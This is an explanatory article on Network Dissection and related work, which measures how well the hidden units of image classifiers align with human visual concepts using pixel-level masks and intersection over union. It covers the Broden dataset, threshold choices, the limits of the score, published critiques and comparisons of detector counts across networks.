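# Measuring how well hidden units of image classifiers align with human concepts, using pixel-level labels

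## Hidden units, visual concepts and the question of alignment

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "bedroom" or "airport terminal". Most classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure tunes on labelled pictures. To classify a picture, the network computes a long series of intermediate values. Nobody decides in advance what these values stand for, but some turn out to correspond to things that people have words for. For example, a value may be high where the picture contains a lamp and low elsewhere.

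Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, and one branch of it measures how closely a hidden unit's value follows a human concept. For images, a standard approach is to compare, pixel by pixel, where the value is high with where annotators marked the concept. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gave this comparison the form that most later work has either followed or criticized.

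### What a convolutional classifier computes

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes the grid through a sequence of layers, each working on the output of the one before. A convolutional layer contains a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. Each filter slides across the incoming grid. At every position, the network multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights, adds the products and writes the sum into a new grid. Negative sums then usually become zero, and in some layers a "pooling" step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid, as Zeiler and Fergus (2013) describe in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. The final layers drop the grid arrangement and produce one probability per category. During training, a procedure compares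 these probabilities with the correct label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

For each picture, a filter produces a new grid of numbers called an activation map. Each number in the map is an activation. The filter and its map together are a unit, also called a channel or neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" more broadly, for any single number that depends on the network's input, including weighted combinations of channels.

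In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a convolutional neural network (CNN) on 2.4 million photographs to tell apart 205 kinds of scene. Its first guess was right half the time. The design, AlexNet, is small and old by present standards. It has five convolutional layers. The first has 96 units, each with a map of 55 by 55 values, and the fifth has 256 units, each with a map of 13 by 13. Bau and colleagues describe unit 13 of the fifth layer as a detector of table lamps.

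Suppose the network receives a photograph of a bedroom with a lamp on the left. Unit 13 produces a grid of 169 numbers. If the unit detects lamps as described, most of these numbers are near zero and a few on the left side of the grid are large. The layer's other 255 units produce their own maps from the same photograph, later layers combine all the maps, and the network outputs "bedroom". The training labels named only the scene, so they didn't indicate whether a photograph contained a lamp or where it was.

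Each of the 169 numbers depends on only part of the photograph, called its receptive field. Receptive fields grow with depth because each layer combines values from the layer before. Zhou and colleagues calculated from the architecture alone that, after the pooling step behind the fifth layer, a single value can depend on a square 195 pixels wide, which is most of a picture about 224 pixels across. To measure how much of that square mattered in practice, they covered small patches of a picture, 11 pixels wide, at about 5,000 positions in turn and recorded how far the activation changed each time. The region that made a difference was about 72 pixels wide, averaged over the pictures that activated each unit most strongly. So a large value in the lamp unit's map points to a patch roughly a third as wide as the photograph rather than tracing the lamp's outline.

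### Masks and intersection over union

A segmentation mask assigns "yes" or "no" to every pixel. An annotator who traces the lamp in the bedroom photograph produces a mask, L, with "yes" inside the outline and "no" outside it. We can also turn the unit's activation map for the same photograph into a mask, M, by enlarging the 13 by 13 grid to the size of the picture and marking "yes" wherever the enlarged value exceeds some threshold.

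Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number of pixels in at least one of them:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

If the lamp covers 3,000 pixels, the unit's mask covers 2,000 and the two share 1,000, then 4,000 pixels lie in at least one mask and the IoU is 0.25. The IoU ranges from 0 for masks that share no pixels to 1 for identical masks. It falls when the unit's mask extends beyond the lamp as well as when it misses part of it. A unit active over the entire picture would include the whole lamp but score only about 0.06. For a collection of pictures, the shared pixels and the pixels in at least one mask are each summed over all the pictures before dividing.

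IoU is a strict measure. Two masks of equal size that share half their pixels score only one third. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found that one unit in a larger scene classifier matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09. Yet a simple cutoff on that unit's peak activation separated airplane pictures from pictures of other objects with 85.6% accuracy, weighting both groups equally. The unit was therefore a fairly good sign that an airplane was present, even though it matched the airplane's outline poorly.

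### Inspecting units by hand

Before researchers scored hidden units against pixel-level labels, they studied them by looking at pictures. Zeiler and Fergus took a sample of units and collected the nine image regions that activated each one most. They reported that units in early layers responded to corners and colour edges, while those in later layers responded to dog faces and whole keyboards.

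Zhou and colleagues surveyed paid online workers about what each unit detects. For each unit, the workers saw the 60 pictures that activated it most strongly, cropped to the active region. They named the common theme in their own words, marked the pictures that didn't fit and chose one of six levels for the theme, from simple colours up to whole scenes. To catch careless answers, the researchers inserted three pictures that clearly did not belong. A unit's precision was the share of pictures that fitted its theme, and around 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%. Of the scene classifier's 256 units after the fifth layer, 15 detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each of a different type. Another 115 did not detect objects. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how much the object helps to tell scenes apart (0.84) than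 with how often it appears (0.54).

The corresponding claim about object classifiers was that their units detect parts, such as wheels and heads. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, tested this on 105 annotated parts and found limited support. They favoured the network by correcting the position and shape of each unit's detections, searching for the best combination of units and using images from the training set, yet only 34 parts passed a lenient test of detection. When people instead judged the images that activated each unit most strongly, an average of 7% of units per object class matched a part, and most units matched nothing consistent. Among the few units that contributed most to recognising a class, the share matching a part was 40%. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that this overlap misled earlier observers.

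Hand inspection also takes a lot of work. Viewing sixty pictures for each of 256 units means viewing 15,360 pictures for one layer of one small network, and someone must repeat the work whenever the training data or the network's design changes. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, gave this workload as a reason to automate, since newer networks such as ResNet had far more units.

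A bigger problem was that the results could not be compared between units. Workers chose their own words, and a worker who writes "furniture" will find more fitting pictures than one who writes "bedside lamp", so the same precision can mean different things for two units. The survey also covered only the pictures that activated each unit most strongly, and a unit can seem to match one concept in those pictures but behave quite differently on the rest. Zhou and colleagues show a weighted combination of units whose strongest pictures are consistently heads, but whose IoU with "head" over the whole collection is lower than that of a single unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, add that visual inspection is prone to cherry-picking, deliberate or not, and works like a Rorschach test in which researchers find what they expected. Fixing the list of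 concepts and the labelled pixels beforehand removes much of that freedom and gives a number that means the same thing for every unit.

### Three claims in one word

What the number says about a unit is a separate matter. When people call the lamp unit "interpretable", they may be making any of three claims:

- Coincidence: the unit is active where lamps are, and quiet elsewhere.
- Use: the network relies on the unit for information about lamps, for instance when it decides that a room is a bedroom.
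- Understanding: a person who learns that this is "the lamp unit" can thereby grasp what it does, or foresee what the network will do.

An alignment score such as IoU measures coincidence directly. It doesn't measure the other two, although they may occur with it. This distinction is easy to miss in the field's vocabulary because Bau and colleagues defined interpretability as alignment with human concepts, so they call a layer "more interpretable" when its units coincide with more labels.

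In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering it must impair what the network does with the concept. He accepts that the 2017 method gives evidence for the first condition but objects that it reveals nothing about the second. Bau and colleagues raised the same worry in 2020 when they asked whether a unit's response to trees is a spurious correlation or the unit has a causal role. Answering that requires an intervention such as ablation (switching the unit off).

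An early experiment by Zeiler and Fergus shows that a network's most active unit can be a misleading guide to what its answer depends on. They slid a grey square over a picture of a car and measured how this changed the classifier's answer and the response of the most active unit. The unit responded to the lettering on the car, while the answer depended most on the wheel. This is a single picture, and covering part of an image is not the same as disabling a unit, so the lettering may still have affected the answer.

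Showing that a method helps people understand a network requires evidence from people, and Leavitt and Morcos complain that many studies never collect it in controlled experiments. Their example is saliency maps, which highlight the image regions that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. In one study these maps did not help people predict the network's answers, and in another they helped only weakly, although they look informative. A unit's label could be accurate and just as unhelpful. Conversely, a unit that responds to something easy to describe may score low because the annotators never marked that thing in the images.

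### Why location matters

Even coincidence is hard to establish without knowing where in the picture the unit is active. For example, suppose a unit that responds to road surface is active in all 110 photographs in a collection that show a road, and in no others. 100 of those photographs also show a car, and no other photograph does. If each photograph is labeled only with a list of what it contains, "road" fits the unit perfectly, and "car" has an IoU of 0.91, counted over whole pictures. Without the ten photographs of roads with no cars, both labels would fit equally well.

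Suppose that in one of the street photographs the road covers 12,000 pixels and the car 4,000, while the unit's mask covers 10,000, of which 9,500 lie on the road and 300 on the car. The IoU with "road" is 9,500 / 12,500, or 0.76. With "car" it is 300 / 13,700, or 0.02. The unit's mask therefore matches the road far better than the car in this photograph, a difference that whole-picture labels could not reveal.

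Researchers who train programs to outline objects face the same ambiguity, though their goal is to produce masks and not to label units. Oh et al. (2017) point out in *Exploiting Saliency for Object Segmentation from Image Level Labels* that whole-image labels cannot separate things that nearly always appear together, such as trains and rails, without further information. Lee et al. (2021) named their paper, *Railroad is not a Train*, after this problem.

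Whole pictures can also obscure what real units detect. Zeiler and Fergus examined a late-layer unit whose most strongly activating pictures seemed to have little in common, until a reconstruction of what activated it pointed to the grass in the background. Zhou and colleagues tracked unit 74, which detected roads early in training and cars later. Roads and cars appear together in so many photographs that whole-picture labels might barely have shown the change.

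Most evaluations nevertheless ignore location. In the survey by Oikarinen and colleagues, the only vision studies that compared units with labels pixel by pixel were those using IoU. The rest gave each picture a single value per concept, which takes far less work because nobody has to trace outlines. Recent work tries to recover the lost distinction in other ways. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) averages each unit's activation map into one number, which discards location, and then looks for pictures that closely resemble the unit's strongest ones but leave it nearly inactive. For the road unit, a useful picture would show a car parked on grass. The method works to the extent that the collection contains such pictures.

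Within a single image, masks cannot separate concepts that occupy the same pixels. The leg of a black cat is "cat", "leg" and "black" at once, so a unit active there overlaps with all three. Telling them apart requires other images, such as ones with white cats, table legs and black cars.

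## Scoring a unit against labelled pixels

Telling whether a unit responds to cats, legs or the colour black requires many images with many kinds of label. Bau and colleagues merged five existing image datasets to get labels for everything from colours to whole scenes, then scored every unit in a layer against every label.

### The Broden dataset

The merged collection is the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, or Broden. It is a probing dataset, meaning that researchers show its pictures to a trained network only to study its units. Bau and colleagues took scenes, objects and parts from ADE, more objects from Pascal-Context, more parts from Pascal-Part, materials from OpenSurfaces and textures from the Describable Textures Dataset. A program added the colour labels. The examples in the last column are pictured in the published paper.

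| Category | Concepts | Source | Average pictures per concept | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE | 38 | street |
| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 | flower |
| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 | headboard |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | metal |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | swirly |
| Colour | 11 | computed from the pixels | 59,250 | pink |

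The five collections sometimes use different names for the same thing. Every concept in Broden corresponds to an English word, so Bau and colleagues merged labels that shared a synonym. They ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", so a pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part counts as both "cat" and "leg". They excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine", which can mean a car but could group cars with unrelated machines. They also dropped every label with fewer than ten pictures.

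The rows of the table add up to 1,376, but Broden has only 1,197 concepts. The rows for objects, parts, materials and colours add up to 861, while *Net2Vec* (2018), a later study that uses the same dataset, counts only 682 concepts in these categories. The surplus of 179 must therefore come from these four rows, presumably because some words belong to two categories. For example, a door can be an object in one picture and part of a car in another.

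A program reads the red, green and blue values of each pixel and assigns one of eleven common colour names, based on earlier research into how people name colours. Because this requires no labelling by hand, every picture has colour labels. Each colour appears in an average of 59,250 pictures, so Broden contains at least that many.

Scene and texture labels apply to whole pictures. In a photograph labelled "bedroom", every pixel counts as bedroom, including those on the lamp and ceiling. This makes it hard for a unit to match a scene by detecting one object in it. If beds fill 30% of the pixels in bedroom pictures, a unit that outlines every bed perfectly scores at most 0.3 against "bedroom".

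### From activation maps to a label

Without any further training, Network Dissection passes each Broden picture through the finished network and stores the activation map of every unit. In AlexNet's fifth layer, a map has 169 values, so each unit produces about 10 million values over the whole collection.

Next, the program sets a threshold T for each unit so that only 0.5% of its activations are higher:

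P(a > T) = 0.005

Here a is the unit's activation at a random position in a random picture. Out of 10 million values, about 50,000 exceed the threshold. Each unit needs its own threshold because activations differ in scale, so a value of 20 may be exceptional for one unit and ordinary for another. Since the same fraction of values exceeds each threshold, all units are "active" over roughly the same total area. A unit that responds to something common, such as sky, gets a mask no larger than that of a unit that responds to lamps. A unit that responds to nothing in particular also gets a mask.

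The activation map is much coarser than the labels. A 13 by 13 grid stretched over a picture 227 pixels wide has one value for about every 17 pixels of width. The program places each grid value at the centre of its receptive field, then fills in the rest by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest grid values, with more weight on the closer ones. For example, a pixel halfway between neighbouring values of 4 and 10 gets a 7. In the longer version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues warn that a unit may respond to something off-centre in its receptive field, which would shift the enlarged map by a few pixels.

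The mask M contains every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T. The program sets T on the original grid but applies it to the enlarged map, so the mask covers approximately, not exactly, 0.5% of the pixels.

The program compares this mask with the label mask L of each concept. For 256 units and 1,197 concepts, that makes 306,432 scores for one layer. Over the whole collection, the score is

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

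where x runs over the pictures. Adding before dividing gives large objects more influence than small ones. Suppose a unit's mask and a large lamp share 900 of the 1,000 pixels in their union, while in another picture the unit misses a small lamp of 50 pixels. The average of the two IoUs is 0.45, but the pooled IoU is 900 / 1,050, or 0.86.

Each unit gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU. If that IoU exceeds 0.04, Bau and colleagues call the unit a detector for the concept. They summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of concepts with at least one detector.

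In MIT's results page for the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, 102 of the 256 units pass the cutoff. Together they cover 64 concepts: 32 objects, 20 textures, seven scenes, three parts, one material and one colour. Six units detect grass but count as only one unique detector. "Skyscraper" counts as two, because one unit matches it as an object and two others match it as a scene. The highest score is 0.19, for a car unit. The layer's only lamp unit, number 140, narrowly misses the cutoff with a score that rounds to 0.04.

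Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) write that each unit keeps only its top label, but their released code includes a plotting script that checks the best concept in each of the six categories separately. There, a unit that passes for both "grass" and "green" adds to both counts, so the script's totals are not directly comparable with those on the results page.

### Pictures without the right kind of label

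None of the five source collections has every kind of label. The pictures from the Describable Textures Dataset have texture labels but no object outlines. The ADE photographs have object outlines, but their textures aren't labelled, so a striped sofa in one of them has no "striped" label. If a unit responds to the sofa's stripes, the missing label would make a correct response look like an error.

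Bau and colleagues therefore count pixels only in pictures that have at least one label from the concept's category. For "striped", these are the pictures with texture labels, and for "lamp", the pictures with object labels. Pictures with object labels but no lamp are included because a unit that is often active in them should score lower for "lamp".

The choice of pictures can change the score considerably. Suppose a unit's mask covers 50,000 pixels, of which 20,000 are in pictures with texture labels. "Striped" covers 60,000 pixels, and 15,000 of them are in the mask. Over all of Broden, the IoU would be 15,000 / 95,000, or 0.16. Over the texture pictures alone, it is 15,000 / 65,000, or 0.23.

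The rule also leaves out the remaining 30,000 pixels of the mask, so the unit's score for "striped" would be the same whether they lay on striped sofas or on human faces. The unit would lose that label only if another concept, such as "head", scored higher. Choosing the best label therefore means comparing scores that come from different sets of pictures.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of images with 10,000,000 pixels, a unit's mask covers the top 0.5% of pixels by activation, or 50,000 pixels. Lamps cover 80,000 pixels, and 10,000 of these are in the mask. The union contains 50,000 + 80,000 − 10,000 = 120,000 pixels, so the IoU is 10,000 / 120,000, or 0.083. This is above the cutoff of 0.04, so the unit counts as a lamp detector, even though 80% of its mask lies outside the lamps.

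Suppose a second unit has a mask of the same size that lies entirely within the sky, which covers 1,000,000 pixels. The intersection is 50,000 pixels and the union is 1,000,000, so the IoU is 0.05. This unit is strongly active only on sky, yet it scores lower than the lamp unit because its mask misses 950,000 sky pixels. With the threshold fixed at 0.5%, the mask could not have covered them.

Another way to compare the two units is by how much more often each is active on its concept than expected by chance. A random mask of 50,000 pixels would include about 400 lamp pixels and 5,000 sky pixels. The lamp unit's mask has 25 times the expected number of lamp pixels. The sky unit's mask has ten times the expected number of sky pixels, which is the maximum because all 50,000 of its pixels are sky.

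### The highest possible score and the chance level

Neither of the following limits comes from Bau and colleagues, but both follow from the definition of IoU by simple arithmetic. Let p be the share of pixels that a concept covers, and q the share that the unit's mask covers. The intersection cannot be larger than the smaller of the two masks, and the union cannot be smaller than the larger one. Therefore

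IoU ≤ min(p, q) / max(p, q)

For the chance level, suppose the unit's mask has nothing to do with the concept. A share p of the mask would still fall on the concept by accident. The intersection would then be pq of all pixels and the union p + q − pq, so the expected score is about

pq / (p + q − pq)

The table applies both formulas to a mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels. The last column shows what share of the mask must overlap the concept for the IoU to reach 0.04.

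| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | IoU by chance | Share of the mask needed to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.001 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.003 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.003 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.005 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.005 | impossible |

A score of 0.08 would be nearly perfect for a concept that covers 5% of the pixels but poor for one that covers 0.5%. The strictness of the 0.04 cutoff also varies with the size of the concept. A unit can count as a detector for a small concept when less than a tenth of the unit's mask lies on that concept, but no unit with a mask of this size can count as a detector for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels.

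The AlexNet layer on the MIT page may contain examples of this. Four of its units have "sky" as their best label, with scores between 0.03 and just under 0.04, and none counts as a detector. If sky covers a tenth of the pixels, as in the worked example, roughly 60% to 80% of each unit's mask lies on sky.

A similar limit applies to colours. Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of the pixels. For a colour of that size, the highest possible IoU is 0.055, and a unit passes only if at least about three quarters of its mask has that colour. Only one unit in the layer passes as a colour detector. It matches red with an IoU of 0.08, which is possible only if red covers at most about 6% of the pixels.

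Bau and colleagues describe IoU as an objective score that is comparable across networks. This is reasonable for a single concept, because units from different networks are scored against the same labels and have masks of about the same size. The same reasoning does not support comparing a lamp unit's score with a sky unit's, because the two are scored against different labels.

q is 0.005 over the whole of Broden, but not within each category's pictures. Suppose the texture pictures make up a tenth of the collection and contain half of a unit's mask. The mask then covers 2.5% of the pixels in those pictures, five times the overall share. If the 47 textures are equally common and each picture has only one, a texture covers about 2% of those pixels. The highest possible IoU is then about 0.85, compared with about 0.23 if q were 0.005. A unit that responds strongly to patterned surfaces can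 therefore score higher on textures than the table would allow. This may partly explain why the AlexNet layer has detectors for 20 of the 47 textures but only 32 of the 584 objects, although the network may also have learned more textures. The colour labels cover every picture, so q stays close to 0.005 for colours.

### What a different threshold would change

Zhou and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.5% to identify the specific things a unit responds to. They tried values from 0.25% to 4% on AlexNet's fifth layer. The method found fewer objects with thresholds tighter than 0.5%, while looser ones gave more units general labels such as colours, textures and large regions. For example, one unit responded most strongly to paintings and another to horses, but with a loose threshold the best label for both was "brown".

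The limits above predict some of this shift. When the mask grows from 0.5% to 4% of the pixels, the highest possible IoU rises from 0.055 to 0.44 for an average colour and falls from 1 to 0.125 for an object that covers 0.5% of the pixels. The label can therefore change from "horse" to "brown" even if the unit's weaker activations are only loosely related to the colour.

Mask size may not fully explain the shift towards colours. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports the same shift in 100 randomly chosen units, but also finds that high and low activation ranges favour different categories when the ranges are equally large. It concludes that units respond to different concepts at different levels of activation. If so, the label from Network Dissection describes only a unit's strongest responses. *Net2Vec* kept the 0.5% threshold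 so that its results would match the original method.

### Is an overlap of 30% too low?

Freiesleben finds the published scores unimpressive. Even the best example units have an IoU of only about 30%, which he takes to mean that the human concept and the unit's activity "match only to 30%". He also calls the cutoff of 0.04 surprisingly low and notes that Bau and colleagues do not explain it. He adds that only a small fraction of the units pass, even in ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors.

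His figure agrees with the project website, where Bau and colleagues display 30 units from three networks that match houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes. The highest score is 0.293, for a train unit in ResNet-152, and about half score below 0.14. The researchers selected these examples to illustrate the method, so typical units presumably score lower.

We cannot tell from IoU alone what share of a unit's mask lies on a concept, because we also need to know how much of the pictures the concept covers. If trains and the mask cover equal areas, an IoU of 0.293 means that 45% of the mask lies on trains. If trains cover 1.7% of the pixels and the mask covers 0.5%, the same score means that the entire mask lies on trains. The share could also be as low as 29%, if trains cover a smaller area than the mask and the mask includes all of them.

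The cutoff of 0.04 is also further above chance than it may seem. The union is at least as large as the concept, so the IoU cannot exceed the overlap divided by the concept's area. The concept must therefore be at least IoU / q times as common inside the mask, where the unit is strongly active, as in the pictures overall. With a q of 0.005, this factor is at least 8 for every unit that passes the cutoff.

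This argument has two weaknesses. First, q can be larger within a category's pictures. If q is 0.025, as in the texture example, the concept needs to be only 1.6 times as common inside the mask. Second, each unit gets the highest of 1,197 scores, which will be above the chance level even for a meaningless unit, especially since active pixels come in clumps. *Net2Vec* reduces a related problem in its search for the best unit for each concept. It chooses the unit on one set of pictures and reports the score on another, so a unit that scored highest by luck tends to score lower on the second set.

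Outlining objects is also difficult for networks that researchers train to do it. Bau and colleagues' 2020 study used a segmentation network, which learns from outlined pictures to predict the concept at each pixel. Its average IoU was 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials. The train unit scored higher than the object average, although the scene classifier's training labels contained no outlines. The comparison favors the unit, because it sets one of the best units against an average over hundreds of objects, many of which may be rare or small. Still, it suggests that a unit's IoU shouldn't be judged against 100%.

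Coarse activation maps lower the scores further. ResNet-152's last convolutional layer has a grid of only 7 by 7 values, so each value stands for a square about 32 pixels wide. Small shifts also lower the scores. If a unit's mask and the object are identical squares of 40 by 40 pixels, moving the mask four pixels across and four down reduces the IoU from 1 to 0.68. A low score may therefore reflect an imprecise outline of the right object. This may be why the airplane unit had a low IoU even though it was a fairly good sign of airplanes.

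These points answer Freiesleben best when the concept is large. A sky unit that scores 0.04 may be close to the highest score it could get. When a concept is about as large as the mask, the highest possible IoU is close to 1, so the size limit does not explain a low score. The lamp unit in the worked example could have reached 0.625 but scored 0.083, because 80% of its mask was not on lamps. Coarse maps might account for some of that, if the mask spilled over the edges of the lamps, but not for activity in pictures without any lamp. The size limit also gives no reason to call this unit a lamp detector.

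Freiesleben is also right that the cutoff lacks a justification. Bau and colleagues observe that changing the cutoff changes the number of detectors in every network but not the order of the networks. That supports using the counts to compare networks, but not calling any particular unit a detector. Freiesleben also claims that few units pass, but the MIT page shows that 40% of the units in one AlexNet layer do, although this figure depends on the same unexplained cutoff.

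The size limit can also affect which label a unit gets, a problem Freiesleben does not mention. In the earlier example, sky covers 1,000,000 of the pictures' 10,000,000 pixels. Suppose airplanes cover 30,000, and a unit's mask has 45,000 pixels on sky and 5,000 on airplanes. Its IoU is 45,000 / 1,005,000, or 0.045, with "sky" and 5,000 / 75,000, or 0.067, with "airplane". The method therefore labels it an airplane detector, although 90% of its mask is sky. Someone who reads "airplane" would expect the unit to be active mainly on airplanes, though one could defend the label because airplanes are 33 times as common inside the mask as in the pictures overall, while sky is only nine times as common.

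The 30% overlap is thus weaker evidence against the units than Freiesleben suggests, but his doubts about the word "detector" are justified. If researchers reported the areas of the mask and the concept with each IoU, readers could calculate the share of the mask that lies on the concept, which would settle many individual cases.

### What changed in 2020

In 2020, Bau and colleagues published a revised method in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They applied it to VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers. They tested the classifier on photographs that were not in its training data, 100 for each of 365 kinds of scene.

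In the largest change, Bau and colleagues replaced Broden's labels with ones from the segmentation network, which marked the objects, parts and materials in each photograph. A program again assigned the colours. This lets them study any collection of pictures, including computer-generated ones, but the segmentation network's mistakes can now raise or lower a unit's score.

The list of concepts grew to 1,825, with no scenes or textures. Of these, 1,452 are parts, mostly because Bau and colleagues divided each of the 335 objects into top, bottom, left and right halves and counted the resulting 1,340 halves as parts. A unit that responds only to the upper half of a bus can therefore get a label that fits, whereas Broden did not distinguish these halves.

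The segmentation network checks every photograph for every concept, so pictures no longer have to be left out for lacking the right kind of label. Concepts in every category are scored on the same pixels, and q is the same for all of them. This removes the complication that made texture and object scores hard to compare in Broden.

Bau and colleagues also doubled the size of the masks by setting the threshold at the top 1% of a unit's activations. The program now sets the threshold after enlarging the map rather than before. They kept the IoU cutoff of 0.04, so large concepts can reach it more easily. A concept can now cover up to 25% of the pixels and still have a detector, compared with 12.5% before. It needs to be only four times as common inside the mask as in the photographs overall, rather than eight times. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, the highest possible IoU rises from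 0.10 to 0.20, and the chance level rises from about 0.005 to 0.008.

In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, units matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and eight of the eleven colours. The AlexNet layer had matched only one colour under the older method. The larger masks probably contributed to this difference, since they raise the highest possible IoU for an average colour from 0.055 to 0.11. But the network, the photographs and the labels also changed, so we can't tell from these two results how much of the difference comes from the threshold.

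## What detector counts showed across layers, networks and rotated axes

In 2017, Bau and colleagues compared networks by their number of unique detectors, keeping the pictures, labels and thresholds fixed. The networks date from 2012 to 2017. Most comparisons concern the last convolutional layer, where object detectors are most common.

### Early and late layers

Colour and texture detectors dominated AlexNet's first two layers, and detectors for objects and parts became more common towards the fifth. Descriptions written by people follow the same order. Zhou and colleagues sorted the units of a scene-trained AlexNet by type of description, leaving out units whose descriptions raters rejected:

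| Layer | Units with an accepted description | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Colours and textures account for 55 of the 57 units in the first layer but only 35 of the 194 in the fifth. Some of this difference is unavoidable in a convolutional network. Each value in AlexNet's first layer depends on a square 11 pixels wide, which can show a colour or a fine pattern but rarely a whole object.

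Bau and colleagues found no sign that units in the fifth layer followed this order during training, detecting textures first and objects later. Object and part detectors began to appear in that layer after about 10,000 training steps of 256 photographs each, roughly one pass through the training photographs.

### Architectures and training pictures

Zhou and colleagues rank five convolutional architectures by their unique detectors:

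ResNet > DenseNet > VGG > GoogLeNet > AlexNet

"Network Dissection" suggests that deeper architectures are more interpretable, but the number of unique detectors doesn't always increase with depth. The 161-layer DenseNet has fewer unique detectors than the 152-layer ResNet, and the 22-layer GoogLeNet has fewer than the 16-layer VGG-16.

Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 object categories. Bau and colleagues explain that a scene contains several objects, so detecting objects helps a network recognise it. The counting method may also contribute, because many ImageNet categories are dog breeds, and units for different breeds would probably all get the label "dog", which counts only once.

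Zhou and colleagues also took AlexNets trained on one collection and continued training them on the other. Of the 256 fifth-layer units, 139 kept their labels in the network that went from ImageNet to scenes, and 135 did in the network that went from scenes to ImageNet. In the first network, two dog detectors began detecting horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures, and a detector of white dogs began detecting waterfalls. Of its 117 units that changed, all but eight switched to a concept with a similar shape, texture, colour or type of object.

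### Training without labels

A self-supervised network learns from a task that needs no human labels, such as restoring the colours of a grey photograph. Zhou and colleagues dissected 12 of these networks, nearly all based on AlexNet, and found many texture detectors but few object detectors. The kinds of detectors varied with the task. The network that restored colours had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it only received grey pictures. A network that predicted the sounds accompanying video frames had some detectors for objects and parts.

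Bau and colleagues concluded that self-supervision was much weaker than labelled training at producing interpretable units. This was true of the tasks they tested, but later methods gave different results. *UniMoCo* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2021) used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of one picture and different outputs for different pictures. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% or 100% of the labels. The number of unique detectors was highest with 10% and showed no clear trend. The total number of detectors, which counts every unit above the cutoff, rose with the share of labels. Yet the contrastive network trained with no labels had more detectors in total than an ordinary classifier trained with all the labels.

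### Batch normalisation

During training, batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread over a small batch of pictures. Bau and colleagues trained a scene-classifying AlexNet with it and found far fewer detectors, although accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% instead of about 50.0%). Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the drop, since three ordinary AlexNets with different starting weights had counts similar to one another. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

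The researchers suspected that batch normalisation lets a network rotate its axes easily during training, so that concepts no longer line up with single units. However, ResNet and DenseNet use batch normalisation throughout and still top the ranking. Whatever its effect in AlexNet, batch normalisation doesn't prevent a network from having many unique detectors.

### Why wide layers have more unique detectors

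ResNet-152 also has a much wider last layer, with 2,048 units against 512 in VGG-16 and 256 in AlexNet. More units mean more chances to match another concept. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their count may favour large networks. When they divided the count by the number of units in the layer, VGG came first. They still preferred the raw count because it better reflects how many different concepts a layer covers.

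A simple model, which does not come from their paper, shows how both numbers depend on width. Suppose about 40% of a layer's units are detectors, and each is equally likely to match any of 100 concepts. A layer with k detectors then has an expected

100 × (1 − 0.99^k)

unique detectors. With a pool of 100 concepts, the model matches the 64 unique detectors of the AlexNet layer on MIT's results page.

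| Units in the layer | Detectors | Expected unique detectors | Unique detectors per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 102 | 64 | 25% |
| 768 | 306 | 95 | 12% |
| 1,024 | 408 | 98 | 10% |
| 2,048 | 816 | 100 | 5% |

The units are equally good in every row, but the raw count rises by more than half and the ratio falls to a fifth of its original value. The raw count therefore favours wide layers, while the ratio favours narrow ones. The share of units that are detectors would measure the typical unit more fairly, but it doesn't show how many different concepts the layer covers.

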